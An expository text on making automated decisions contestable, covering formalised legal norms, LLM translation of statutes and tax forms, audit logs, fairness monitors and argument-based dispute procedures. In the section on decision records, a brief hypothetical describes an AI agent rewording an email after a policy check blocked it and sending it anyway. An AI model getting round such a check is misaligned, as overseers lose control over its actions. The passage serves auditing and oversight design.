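In the *interpretation* stage they turn abstract requirements into something a computer could test. Airlines usually divide similar seats into tiers, each with its own preset price range, and open a more expensive tier when the cheaper one has sold out. From the phrase "comparable to previous years' prices" and the point about booking tiers, Aler Tubella and colleagues derive two norms that Lufthansa could set for itself:

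- **The booking norm:** cheaper tiers must sell out before more expensive tiers go on sale.
- **The price norm:** the price range of a tier may not differ by more than 30 per cent from the average price of the same tier, on the same route and the same day, over the previous five years.

*Formalisation* puts the norms into a rule-based language precise enough to detect a violation. If *p* is any price in a tier's current range and *p̄* is the five-year average, the price norm becomes

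|*p* − *p̄*| ≤ 0.3 *p̄*.

The choice of language depends on the setting. In an online marketplace, where buyers and sellers have fixed roles and few possible actions, existing methods for monitoring norms may be enough. Heavily regulated fields need more expressive languages. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest adapting those that companies already use to check their business processes.

The final stage is *negotiation and validation*. Product managers, developers, testers, legal experts and, where possible, users and regulators discuss whether the proposed contract interprets the law accurately. Ideally they do this after every stage, since an error in the list of laws is easier to fix before anyone has written code based on it.

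### What the 30 per cent decided

The number 30, the five years and the tiers were all choices that do not appear in the phrase "comparable to previous years' prices", and each would affect who wins a dispute.

Because the norm uses a five-year average, the limit depends on earlier prices as well as last year's. Suppose a tier cost €100 last year. If prices had been flat for five years, the norm allows €130 this year. If they had been rising by 5 per cent a year, the average is only €91 and the limit is €118. If they had been falling by 5 per cent a year, the limit is €144. The authority compared fares with the previous year only, and could have reached a different figure with a longer period. The norm also restricts low prices, so a sale at 40 per cent below the average would be a violation, even though few passengers would object. "The same day" is unclear too. It might mean the same date,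 but then a busy Monday this year would mostly be compared with other weekdays in earlier years.

The biggest choice was to regulate the price of each tier rather than the average price passengers pay. Suppose a flight has 100 seats and two tiers, at €100 and €200. Last year the airline put 60 seats in the cheap tier and 40 in the expensive one, so the average fare on a full flight was €140. This year it puts 20 seats in the cheap tier and 80 in the expensive one, which raises the average by 29 per cent to €180. Neither tier's price has changed, and the cheap seats still sell out first. Both norms therefore hold, although passengers face almost exactly the average increase that led to the investigation. The airline could even put no seats in the cheap tier, which would then count as sold out from the start. Somebody who noticed this gap could close it with a third norm on the number of seats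 in each tier.

Lufthansa's reply to the authority shows how much depends on the measure. An executive told Reuters (2018) that around 5 per cent of customers had paid 25 to 30 per cent more, mostly at peak times such as Monday mornings, and that the airline would seek a correction. A norm fixed in advance would have prevented the two sides from arguing about the measure afterwards. But neither norm accounts for easyJet's arrival or the missing seats, which persuaded the authority not to act.

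### Rules with exceptions

Legal rules are rarely as simple as a percentage. Most have exceptions, which a formal language has to express without contradiction. One language that can do this is defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that it has symbols for obligations [O], permissions [P] and prohibitions [F]. "Defeasible" means that a rule normally leads to its conclusion, but a stronger rule can override it.

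Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, work with an Australian consumer code for telephone companies. Under this code, a company may not close a customer's complaint unless, among other exceptions, the customer consents. In simplified form:

*r*₁: complaint ⇒ [O] not close

*r*₂: complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close

*r*₂ > *r*₁

The last line is a ranking, which gives *r*₂ priority when both rules apply. Suppose a company closes a complaint and a checker has to establish whether that was allowed. The checker looks for a rule that permits closing and finds *r*₂. If the customer did not consent, only *r*₁ applies, and the company broke the code. If she did consent, both rules apply, and the ranking lets the checker accept the permission in *r*₂ despite *r*₁. Without the ranking, the two rules would block each other and the checker could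 prove neither conclusion.

### Vague terms, conflicts and changing rules

This logic handles exceptions well when somebody has already identified them, but it does not help with a word like "reasonable". If a policy permits a bank to use age "where reasonable", the people who write the contract can replace the word with a definite test, such as the retirement rule. They then get a clear answer but can no longer consider an unusual case, such as the self-employed woman who plans to work until 75.

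They can also keep the word "reasonable" and make it a condition that a person fills in. Under the formal rule, the bank may then refuse if the use of age is reasonable. The logic is exact, but the result depends on a reviewer's judgment, and two reviewers may disagree about the same refusal. A compromise would be to let the program decide the clear cases and send the rest to a person. For instance, price increases under 10 per cent might pass automatically, while larger ones would need the sort of judgment that the Bundeskartellamt exercised. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their approach to work best where regulation is very clear and concerns the behaviour of the system itself, with little dependence on the outside world, a description that fits Lufthansa's fares poorly.

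Norms can also conflict because the values behind them do. The mortgage example includes a couple who are expecting a child and plan to work part-time after the birth, which would cut their income by a quarter. Payments equal to 28 per cent of their current income would then take 37 per cent. The bank would like to know this, but the couple may regard it as private. The norm settles the conflict mostly in favour of privacy, since customers must tell the bank whatever they tell the tax agency, but nothing more. A ranking can record that result, as it does for *r*₁ and *r*₂, but people have to decide on the ranking. Aler Tubella and colleagues remark that customers who want more privacy could look for another bank, which would probably lend more cautiously because it knew less. Banks can offer this choice only where the law lets them decide how to balance the two values.

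Other norms fail because circumstances change. A bank might promise that its mortgage rate will never exceed one and a half times the central bank's rate. When the central bank's rate is 4 per cent, the limit is 6 per cent. When it falls to zero, as it did in the euro area in 2016, the bank would have to lend without interest. A limit of two percentage points above the central bank's rate gives the same 6 per cent in the first case and a workable 2 per cent in the second, though Aler Tubella and colleagues think it might be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Anyone who proposes a numerical norm should therefore test it on extreme values as well as current ones. Statutes change too, so a contract needs dated versions, and somebody has to repeat the interpretation after each change.

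### Translation by language models

Encoding legal text by hand takes a lot of work. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. Researchers have therefore asked whether language models can do it instead.

Early results were mixed. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), a typical example, reports that models quickly turned American tax statutes into usable code, "though with many errors", and performed inconsistently on similar prompts. Horner and colleagues describe several kinds of mistake. One model formalised four exceptions that allow a company to close a complaint but left out the general rule against closing it, so a checker using that version would never find a violation. Another turned the permission to close a complaint into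 an obligation. Models also added conditions that were not in the text, or joined two conditions with "and" where the text meant "or".

By late 2026 the best models did much better, at least on text that is already close to a program. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used models to translate American tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code in the language Lean. Each box a taxpayer has to calculate became a separate function. The researchers ran the code on sample returns with known answers, and when a box came out wrong, the model rewrote only the function for that box. They compared this targeted repair with ordinary self-debugging, in which the model sees the test results and revises the program in its own way. They then tested the code on different returns, written by accountants and not used in the repair.

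| Model | 2024 forms, one attempt | 2025 forms, one attempt | 2025 forms, targeted repair | 2025 forms, self-debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.2% | 52.5% | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 29.4% | 17.5% | 95% | 37.5% |

The percentages are the share of returns that the code calculated entirely correctly. GPT-6 got 66 per cent right when it worked out each 2025 return directly, with web access but without writing formal rules first. This is a good reason to translate a policy once and run the result instead of asking a model to judge each case. All three models did worse on the newer forms when given one attempt. This may be because their training data contained less about the new rules, or because the forms had become more complicated. An organisation therefore can't assume that a method that worked on last year's policy will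 work on this year's. Self-debugging can also make results worse, as it did on the 2024 forms, where it lowered GPT-6's score from 100 to 86.3 per cent.

Code with a perfect score can still contain mistakes, because the final test returns exercised only about 73 per cent of the branches, the alternative paths for different taxpayers. Han and colleagues therefore also picked 50 boxes at random and compared Claude Opus 5.5's code with a reference version. An AI coding tool proved that the two versions of 43 boxes were equivalent for every possible input, and it found inputs on which the versions of the other seven differed. Six of these differences were mistakes by Opus. The seventh showed that a hand-coded policy used as the gold standard can also be wrong, because the reference gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

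Tax forms leave a model little to interpret, because the authorities have already turned the statutes into instructions for ordinary people. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) gave nine models the harder task of formalising ten provisions of European law, including the article of the General Data Protection Regulation on automated decisions. Each model produced a tree of conditions, joined by operators such as "and" and "or", that ends in a yes or no. The researchers used one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, to match the conditions in different trees. They then used a SAT solver, a program that searches through combinations of true and false, to find every set of facts on which two trees give different answers.

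About half of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare differed on at least some facts. This rate doesn't measure error, because two models can produce the same wrong reading, and sometimes did. The rate varied a great deal between provisions. The models were older than the ones in the tax experiment and were given only the text of each provision, without the guidelines and case law a lawyer would consult, so newer models with better materials should differ less.

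Some of the disagreements were plain mistakes. Under European consumer law, a contract term can count as not individually negotiated because the supplier drafted it in advance, or because the supplier cannot prove that any negotiation took place. The model Kimi K2.5 required both. In an invented case, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries, gives the customer no chance to change it, and cannot prove that they negotiated. Nobody drafted the clause beforehand, so it is not unfair under Kimi's version of the rule, and the customer would lose her claim.

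Better models would not remove every disagreement. Eight models split evenly on whether the European Union's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for the police, based on their faces. The answer depends on whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or applies only to lawfully acquired data. The European Commission's guidelines and civil-society groups read the clause differently, and any model's translation of it has to adopt one of the two readings.

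Other researchers look for errors by having a model turn a rule into logic and back again, then testing whether the meaning is unchanged. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies this method to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. The method should help catch invented or missing conditions. It is less likely to help with a clause like the one in the AI Act, since a model that translates consistently can make the same contested choice each time.

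### Who interprets the law

The most serious objection to this approach is that it hands the interpretation of law to engineers. When a court decides whether a price is comparable or the use of age is reasonable, it gives reasons in public, and the losing side can usually appeal. When a development team writes "30 per cent" into a contract, it makes the same kind of decision in a meeting. If a language model writes the first draft, the team may not realise there was a decision to make.

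Aler Tubella and colleagues address this in the last stage of their procedure, when regulators and users can examine the norms before anyone relies on them. Lawyers take part from the beginning. The approval they most want is the regulator's, because if the regulator accepts the contract, proof that a decision followed the norms is enough to dismiss a complaint. This is reasonable, and regulators already approve detailed standards in many industries, but it makes a mistake in the norms more harmful. If the Bundeskartellamt had approved the booking norm and the price norm without noticing that the airline could move seats between tiers, a passenger who complained about that would have lost. Consulting users offers limited protection, since the procedure calls for it only where possible and gives users no power to reject a norm.

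Approval is worth more if the people who give it can see what they are approving. Regulators and borrowers' associations can't be expected to read 10,000 lines of code, but they could judge cases. Vernie and Grabmair have a language model turn selected disagreements between formal versions into short stories, like the one about the gym, so that a lawyer can say which answer is right. The story may not match the logic exactly, and a right answer in one case is only weak evidence that the rest of the formalisation is correct. Still, a borrower needs no training in logic to say whether a self-employed woman who plans to work until 75 should count as retired at 67.

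The repairs in the tax experiment also depended on test cases with agreed answers, which already existed as sample returns with known results. For a lending policy, the bank, its regulator and its customers would first have to write the cases and agree on the answers. Where they can't agree, the policy has no settled meaning for a checker to apply, and it would be better to leave that question to a person than to let whoever writes the code settle it.

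## Checking a decision from its record

A program can test a decision against a policy only if somebody has kept the relevant facts. If the bank refused the 52-year-old in March and she complains in June, checking the refusal requires knowing which data and which model produced it. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore count record keeping among the requirements of a contestable system, and recommend the version control that software engineers already use.

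### What to store

The decision record for her loan would contain:

- **The inputs.** These are her application and anything else the system used, such as her credit report as it stood that day.
- **The output.** This is the refusal, with any score the system calculated.
- **The system version.** A bank that retrains its model every week will have a dozen newer models by June, and the checker has to examine the one that refused her.
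- **The state of the world.** A norm may depend on facts outside the system, such as the pension age or the central bank's interest rate at the time.

Some norms also depend on events. The booking norm requires an airline to sell out each cheaper tier before opening the next, so a checker has to know when each tier sold out and when the next went on sale. If the airline opened its €200 tier at 14:05 and sold the last €100 seat at 14:10, it broke the norm, but a passenger could not tell that from a ticket.

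The facts needed to check a decision depend on the policy, so the people who write the norms should also decide what to store. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a norm requires some field and the record omits that field throughout, nobody can tell from the record whether the system complied, however many events it logged.

They write about AI agents, programs that send emails, query databases and make payments on a person's behalf, but much of what they describe also applies to loans. A log may show that an agent queried a database but not what it asked for or received. A log may also lack context. Suppose an agent queries customer records and writes an email, a policy check blocks the email, and the agent rewords it and sends it. If the log contains only the query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a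 way around it. Similarly, a loan officer might enter an application three times with slightly different figures and keep only the last attempt.

The bank also controls the evidence that may be used against it. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, a hash-chained log uses a digital fingerprint to link each entry to the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the bank's system. This protection need not be slow. A program called Aegis checked agents' actions and produced signed, chained records with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But a signature proves only that nobody changed an entry after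 signing it, so if the bank wrongly listed the applicant as unemployed, the signed log will still contain that mistake.

### Replaying a decision

When records are incomplete, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest rerunning the decision under a monitoring program. They expect this to reveal some breaches but not all. In the loan case, the woman could supply her application again and the bank could load the model from March. If the model refuses the ten-year loan again, the checker can change her age from 52 to 42 and rerun it. An approval would be strong evidence that the bank refused her because of her age.

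A replay is reliable only if it uses the original inputs and model. If the bank has overwritten the March model, the June model may approve her, but that reveals little about the March decision. A replay also can't reconstruct events outside the system. Rerunning an airline's pricing program won't show when the last cheap seat sold on a particular Tuesday, although the sales ledger might.

Researchers have tried to recover other missing evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage without logs. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. The method helps to show who was responsible, but Nian and colleagues say it cannot show whether anyone complied with a policy.

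Keeping everything would avoid these problems, but Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that it could conflict with data protection. A bank that keeps full records of every application holds financial details about many people it refused who never became customers. Deleting the data protects those people from leaks and misuse, but it also destroys the evidence they would need to contest the decision.

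The bank can reduce the conflict by storing only what the policy requires. To apply the retirement rule, it needs the loan's end date, the retirement date and the decision, not a year of bank statements. But a narrow record can be checked only against norms somebody thought of in advance. If a regulator later adds one, it may be impossible to check older decisions against it. Replay is useful here when the check needs only the applicant's own data, because she can supply that again but not anyone else's.

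### Three verdicts

A checkable norm can usually take the form "if this condition held, this requirement had to be met". For example, one of the mortgage norms becomes "if the monthly payments were less than 30 per cent of the applicant's expected income, the bank had to approve the loan". The checker looks up the income, the payments and the decision, and returns one of three verdicts: *compliant*, *in breach*, or *undetermined* because a fact is missing.

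| | Bank approved | Bank refused | Decision not on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments under 30% of income | Compliant | In breach | Undetermined |
| Payments 30% or more | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| Income not on record | Compliant | Undetermined | Undetermined |

A missing fact matters only if it could change the answer. If the bank approved the loan, it complied with this norm whatever the applicant's income was. The result about omitted fields applies to fields a norm needs in every case, and a conditional norm may have few of those.

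A verdict can become undetermined under the price norm for airlines, which requires a fare to be within 30 per cent of its tier's five-year average. Suppose an airline charged €90, €95, €100, €105 and €110 in the previous five years. The average is €100, so the norm permits fares from €70 to €130. A fare of €128 passes and one of €135 fails.

Now suppose the airline has lost the record of the year in which it charged €110. The other four prices add up to €390. If *x* is the missing price, the average is (390 + *x*)/5, and a fare *p* is low enough only if

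*p* ≤ 1.3 × (390 + *x*)/5.

The fare of €128 passes if the missing price was €103 but fails if it was €102. Even the fare of €135 would pass if the missing price was €130. The checker can't reach a verdict on either fare without more information, but an approximate fact may be enough. If an old price list shows that the tier cost between €70 and €125 in the missing year, the upper limit on this year's fare is between €119.60 and €133.90.

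| Fare | All five prices known | One price missing | Missing price between €70 and €125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €118 | Compliant | Undetermined | Compliant |
| €128 | Compliant | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| €135 | In breach | Undetermined | In breach |

Averaging only the prices that remain can give the wrong verdict. The four average €97.50, which gives a limit of €126.75, so the checker would wrongly report that the €128 fare was in breach. If the airline lost the records of the two cheapest years instead, the remaining three would average €105 and the €135 fare would wrongly pass. An airline could therefore change the verdict by choosing which records to lose. In the scheme of Dignum and colleagues, the decision-maker's representative has to justify the decision, so it seems right that an undetermined verdict should count against the airline, which was the only party able to keep the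 record.

### Why a fact may be missing

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, developed a way to check policies against incomplete records. Their main example is HIPAA, the American law that protects medical information. They treat a log as a list of basic statements, each of them true, false or unknown, and give four reasons why a statement may be unknown:

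- It requires human judgment, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.
- It concerns the future.
- Another site holds the information.
- The log is missing some past events altogether.

Depending on the reason, the checker can ask a person, wait, or request the other site's data, but there may be no remedy for an event nobody recorded.

Their program checks what it can and returns the rest as a shorter policy. For example, a hospital might have to answer a patient's request for her own records as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. If Alice makes a request on day 3 and the program runs on day 7, before anyone has replied, it cannot give a verdict yet. It returns the remaining conditions: someone in the records department must send Alice her records by day 33, and an earlier reply must not have been feasible. If the log later shows that a records clerk sent her a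 message on day 20, the program can confirm the sender and the date. A person still has to judge whether the message contained her records and whether the hospital could have replied sooner.

Garg and colleagues estimated how much of HIPAA a program could check in this way. Of the law's 84 clauses on transmitting health information, the program could settle every basic statement in 17 and at least 80 per cent of the statements in another 24. In the remaining 43, people would have to settle more than a fifth of the statements. The estimate dates from 2011. A language model could now be used to judge whether a message contained someone's medical records, but the patient could still dispute that judgment.

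Once the program has found compliance or a breach, the method guarantees that filling in more unknown statements will not change that verdict. The guarantee assumes that the statements already on record are correct, but many people who contest a decision dispute those statements. If an applicant proves that she had a job when the bank recorded that she didn't, the checker must correct the entry and start again.

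### Norms that compare people

A checker can test the 30 per cent norm on one application, but not fairness between customers. The equal-treatment norm of Aler Tubella and colleagues compares applicants in the same age bracket who want similar loans and whose incomes are within $100 a month of each other. To show that a bank has broken this norm, a checker needs data about many applicants from the same period and region.

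Suppose three people in the same age bracket ask for the same loan, with payments of $900 a month.

| Applicant | Monthly income | Payments as a share of income | Under the 30% norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $3,050 | 29.5% | The bank must approve |
| Ben | $2,960 | 30.4% | The bank may refuse |
| Carla | $2,870 | 31.4% | The bank may refuse |

The equal-treatment norm changes this. The 30 per cent norm requires the bank to approve Ana, so it must also approve Ben, who earns only $90 less. It must then approve Carla, who earns only $90 less than Ben, even though her income is too far from Ana's for the equal-treatment norm to compare the two directly. Equal treatment alone would let the bank refuse all three. If more people apply, each earning $90 less than the last, the bank will have to lend to someone who earns $2,150 and would spend 42 per cent of it on the mortgage.

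Whether the bank may refuse Carla therefore depends on who else applies. Suppose it refuses her in March and Ben in April, which violates neither norm. Then Ana applies in May, and the bank has to approve her. It has now treated Ana and Ben unequally, and if it corrects this by approving Ben, it will have treated Ben and Carla unequally. A checker can call Carla's refusal compliant only after a fixed period has ended, and only for that period.

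A breach of equal treatment also lies in two decisions taken together. If the bank approves Ben and refuses Carla, it has treated them differently, but the mistake might have been approving Ben. Freiesleben and colleagues found the same weakness in counterfactual explanations. Here Ana's case shows that approving Ben was right, because the bank had to approve her and therefore him. Unless some norm fixes at least one answer, a checker can find unequal treatment but can't tell who was entitled to a loan.

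One way to stop the chain is to use fixed brackets, as the norm already does for age. If the brackets are 40 to 44 and 45 to 49, the chain stops at the edge of each. The drawback is that the bank must treat a 40-year-old like a 44-year-old, but may treat a 44-year-old and a 45-year-old differently.

Another solution is an exception that lets the bank refuse anyone whose payments reach 30 per cent of income, whatever it decided about similar people. This is easy to check, but it takes the protection away from Ben, who earns about $40 too little to stay below 30 per cent.

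A third solution is to let outcomes differ in proportion to the difference between people. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a well-known version of this condition. For any two people *x* and *x′*,

*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)) ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*),

where each *d* measures a difference, between outcomes on the left and between people on the right, and *L* is a constant. This works well for interest rates. If the bank may vary the rate by 0.1 percentage points for each $100 of income, the rates it offers Ana and Carla may differ by up to 0.18 points. It works badly for a choice between approval and refusal, because there is nothing in between, unless the bank is prepared to draw lots. Whoever writes a policy for such decisions has to choose between a firm cut-off and equal treatment for people on either side of it.

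Carla may also have trouble finding out about Ben. Dignum and colleagues suggest that someone could contest a decision because the system approved "a person who has the same properties as me", but applicants can't normally see each other's files. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, propose letting people submit unlimited new requests with different data. Carla could then enter an income of $2,960 and see whether the answer changes, without learning anything about Ben. That would show how the system treats an invented applicant today, which is weaker evidence than how the bank treated a real one. Unlimited requests would also help people reconstruct the model, so Huang and Grote would restrict them.

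### The interrogation method

*Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) turns this kind of questioning into a formal procedure with three parts: a program called the investigator, a system called the suspect, and an acceptance rule.

1. The investigator uses the policy to choose a topic, which consists of a set of inputs and a list of labels that could describe the results.
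2. The suspect is the system under investigation, inside a program that enables it to answer. It processes each input in the topic and attaches the label that fits the output. Each pair of an input and a label is an "argument".
3. Two arguments attack each other if their inputs are similar but their labels differ.
4. The acceptance rule uses the pattern of attacks to determine whether the system behaves consistently enough to satisfy the policy.

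The usual alternative is to count how often a system follows a norm. A system that scores 90 per cent could still violate the norm for every member of a small group. Looking for conflicts between similar inputs can reveal such failures. Aler Tubella and colleagues present their method as a complement to statistics.

The paper's example is a program that takes a user and a film and recommends ten other films. Some kinds of film are rare in its data, which can make the recommendations worse. The policy therefore contains one norm: if the film is an independent action film directed by a woman, the recommendations must cover at least ten genres. The suspect labels each list as having high, medium or low variety. One of the paper's definitions of "high" requires at least ten genres, but the one the suspect uses requires more than ten, so a list with exactly ten would satisfy the norm and still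 be labeled "medium".

Two inputs count as similar if they have the same user and their films have similar keywords. The investigator has seven topics: films by women, independent films, action films, and every combination of these.

Aler Tubella and colleagues trained the recommender on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but questioned it about only a small part of the data. They report the results for one topic, films directed by women. The suspect produced ten arguments. Nothing attacked arguments 1, 5 and 7, and there were nine conflicting pairs among the other seven.

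They then used two standard methods from argumentation theory to find arguments that can be accepted together. Grounded semantics, the cautious method, yielded only the three arguments that nothing attacked. Stable semantics yielded four groups whose members do not attack each other but together attack every argument outside the group. Argument 2, which described a list as highly varied, belonged to only one of these groups, so Aler Tubella and colleagues considered the evidence for it weak.

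They give no overall verdict on whether the recommender complied. The topic they report is broader than the norm, which covers only independent action films. An argument may also go unattacked only because the sample contains no similar film, in which case its acceptance means little. The example also contains a mistake. Arguments 2, 3, 6 and 8 all attack one another, so they would need four different labels, but there are only three.

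The acceptance rule has a more serious problem. The strict version passes a topic if every label in it appears in every group of arguments that the chosen method accepts. The lenient version requires each label to appear in at least one group. The film topics contain all three labels, so a recommender that always produced highly varied lists would fail both versions, because "medium" and "low" would never appear. If the topic contained only "high", the suspect would report only its highly varied lists, and one such list would be enough for it to pass. A sensible rule would have to collect all three labels and then require "high" for every film the norm covers, which is close to checking each case in turn.

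The search for conflicts does not depend on that rule. It finds specific pairs of inputs that the system treated differently, and a person can understand and dispute such a pair without knowing argumentation theory. But whoever does the search must be able to run the system on inputs they choose, and people outside the organisation often can't.

### Monitoring fairness while a system runs

The same kind of comparison works on real decisions as they happen. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues built a tool called Clemont (*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, 2025) that compares each new decision with all the earlier ones. It raises an alarm if two inputs are at most *ε* apart but their outputs are more than *δ* apart. It also lists the earlier cases that conflict with the new one, called the witness set, so that people can examine them.

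If the bank approves Ana and refuses Ben, Clemont raises an alarm and lists Ana. If the bank approves Ben too but refuses Carla, the alarm comes one step later and lists Ben. As long as people keep applying at intervals of less than $100, the bank can change where the alarm occurs but can't avoid it, except by approving everyone.

In 2019 Aler Tubella and colleagues considered it very inefficient to compare each decision with all previous ones. Clemont makes such checks much more practical. One of its algorithms sorts past inputs into boxes as wide as the permitted difference. If incomes could differ by at most $100, it would compare a new applicant only with people in the same income box or a neighbouring one. Gupta and colleagues ran their monitors on a sequence of 10.5 million records with artificial decisions. For large image classifiers, a check took between a fraction of a second and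 a few seconds. The fairness datasets, with at most about 49,000 people, were small enough that comparing everyone with everyone was fastest.

Conflicting decisions appeared in most of the tests. Models specially trained to be fair or robust produced fewer conflicts, but often still some.

A single alarm proves that the system sometimes treats similar inputs differently, but a lack of alarms is much weaker evidence of consistent treatment, because perhaps no two similar people have applied. An investigator can fill that gap by testing invented inputs, including rare ones, before anybody suffers a bad decision. A monitor checks what happened to actual applicants, even if they differ from the people the developers had in mind. However, it has to keep every past decision, which makes the conflict with data protection worse. The witness set would be ideal evidence for Carla, but showing it to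 her would disclose Ben's mortgage application.

Norms about groups are easier on privacy in one respect, because a monitor can discard individual decisions and keep only running totals. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool for such norms. One of them, demographic parity, requires two groups to have similar approval rates:

|P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 2)| ≤ *ε*.

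Suppose the policy allows a gap of 10 percentage points, and the bank approves 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women. The gap is 12 points, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't show which of the 52 refused women, if any, should have received a loan, so it is more useful to a regulator who wants the bank to change its system than to a woman contesting her own refusal.

Early results can also mislead. If the bank's first two decisions are to approve a man and refuse a woman, the gap between men's and women's approval rates is 100 percentage points. FairMon lets its users begin with an assumed approval rate, which matters less as real decisions accumulate. It still needs data on each person's group, and Baumeister and colleagues leave formal privacy guarantees for future work.

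Some group norms depend on facts that become known only later, or never. Equalized odds, for example, compares people who had the same true outcome. Baumeister and colleagues tested it on data from COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and their formal norm uses whether each person reoffended within two years. A bank can eventually see which borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a checker would usually have to leave equalized odds undetermined for lending.

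FairMon can also use public records. The European Union requires large online platforms to give reasons for their decisions to remove or restrict content, and collects those reasons in a database. Baumeister and colleagues examined the Google Play Store's decisions in December 2025. Automated systems made over 90 per cent of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content the share often fell below 80 per cent, but approached 100 per cent at weekends. This suggests that the difference depends partly on when human moderators work. It doesn't show that any decisions were wrong, and German speakers may have benefited from the extra human attention. The example is encouraging mainly because outsiders could do the analysis without Google's help.

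Tools for checking fairness continuously have been slow to appear. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) observes that the open-source tools AIF360 and Fairlearn measure a model's fairness only at a single point in time. Amazon sells a service that repeats a fairness test on each new batch of decisions and raises an alarm if the result is clearly outside a permitted range. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes programs that intervene in the decisions themselves.

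Testing each batch separately can miss a small but persistent problem. Suppose the policy allows a gap of 10 points between two groups, and the bank's gap is 12 points every month. With about 2,500 decisions a month, split evenly between the groups, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, so a typical month gives no clear evidence of a breach. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a monitor that adds up the excess from one batch to the next. At 2 points a month, an alarm set at a total of 10 would go off after five months. A lower setting would catch the problem sooner, but the bank would have to investigate more false alarms.

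## Running a contest as an exchange of arguments

A checker with a complete record and a clear norm can reach a verdict in one step, but many disputes are more complicated. The two sides may disagree about a fact, such as the applicant's credit score, and a checker that reads the score from the bank's own record can't verify that the record is right. One side may also appeal to an exception or rebut a reason that looked decisive.

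A self-employed woman of 52 wants a twenty-year loan. The bank refuses because the loan would run until she is 72, and people retire at 67. She replies that she will work until she is 75. The bank answers that its policy counts everyone as retired at 67, whatever their plans. If she then finds a statute that forbids lenders to assume a retirement age for the self-employed, the refusal fails. Each reply changes the outcome, so a checker that stopped after either of the bank's arguments would wrongly approve the refusal.

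### Arguments, attacks and what survives

Formal argumentation is the study, in logic and computer science, of which arguments in a dispute can stand together. The basic method leaves out the content of the arguments and keeps only a list of which ones attack which. The dispute about the twenty-year loan contains four:

- **A:** The bank may refuse, because the loan would outlast her working life.
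- **B:** It would not outlast her working life, because she will work until she is 75.
- **C:** Her plans are irrelevant, because the policy counts everyone as retired at 67.
- **D:** The policy can't do that, because a statute forbids it for the self-employed.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. In *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (2024), van Berkel and Straßer use this standard idea to define the grounded set, which grows in rounds:

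*G*₀ = ∅, and *G*ᵢ₊₁ = every argument that *G*ᵢ defends.

An empty set attacks nothing, so the first round admits only arguments that have no attackers. Before she finds the statute, the only such argument is C. In the second round, C defends A by attacking B, so A is admitted. The third round adds nothing, so A and C survive and the refusal stands. Once she adds D, the first round admits only D. D defeats C, which had kept B out, so the second round admits B without any change to B itself, and the refusal fails.

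Two arguments can also attack each other. If the bank puts an applicant's credit score at 582 and she puts it at 590, the grounded set contains neither claim because each attacks the other. Aler Tubella and colleagues applied this cautious method to film recommendations. A less cautious method looks for the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and defend all their members. It finds two, one with each score, and does not choose between them.

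Someone deciding on a loan needs a single answer, which priorities can provide. With priorities, an attack succeeds only if the attacker is at least as strong as its target. If a newer credit report makes 590 the stronger claim, the attack from 582 fails and 590 survives.

### Suppositions, associations and perceptions

Dignum and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which the decision subject and the bank's representative take turns adding arguments. Each argument has a premise and a conclusion, stated in a vocabulary both sides have agreed on. There are three types of argument.

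A **supposition** puts forward a conclusion without evidence, such as "Your loan should be rejected." It lets the bank open the dialogue without proving everything at once. The applicant can dispute it by supposing the opposite. Dignum and colleagues treat this as equivalent to asking "why?", because the bank must then find a better argument for the same conclusion.

An **association** links a conclusion to premises. In one example, a bank tells someone that she can't apply for a youth loan because she is over 18. She can reply with a stronger association, such as an exception for unemployed people under 25. She can also dispute the premise that she is over 18. Every association comes with a supposition for each of its premises, so she can ask "why?" about any of them.

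A **perception** is based on a fact in the system's inputs. If her identity card shows that she is 26, the exception for people under 25 doesn't apply to her. A perception can still be disputed, for instance if somebody typed in the wrong date of birth.

Suppositions are generally the weakest and perceptions the strongest. How two associations rank depends on the setting. Sometimes the law settles it with an explicit exception, like the one that lets an Australian telephone company close a complaint if the customer consents. Otherwise the ranking may itself be disputed.

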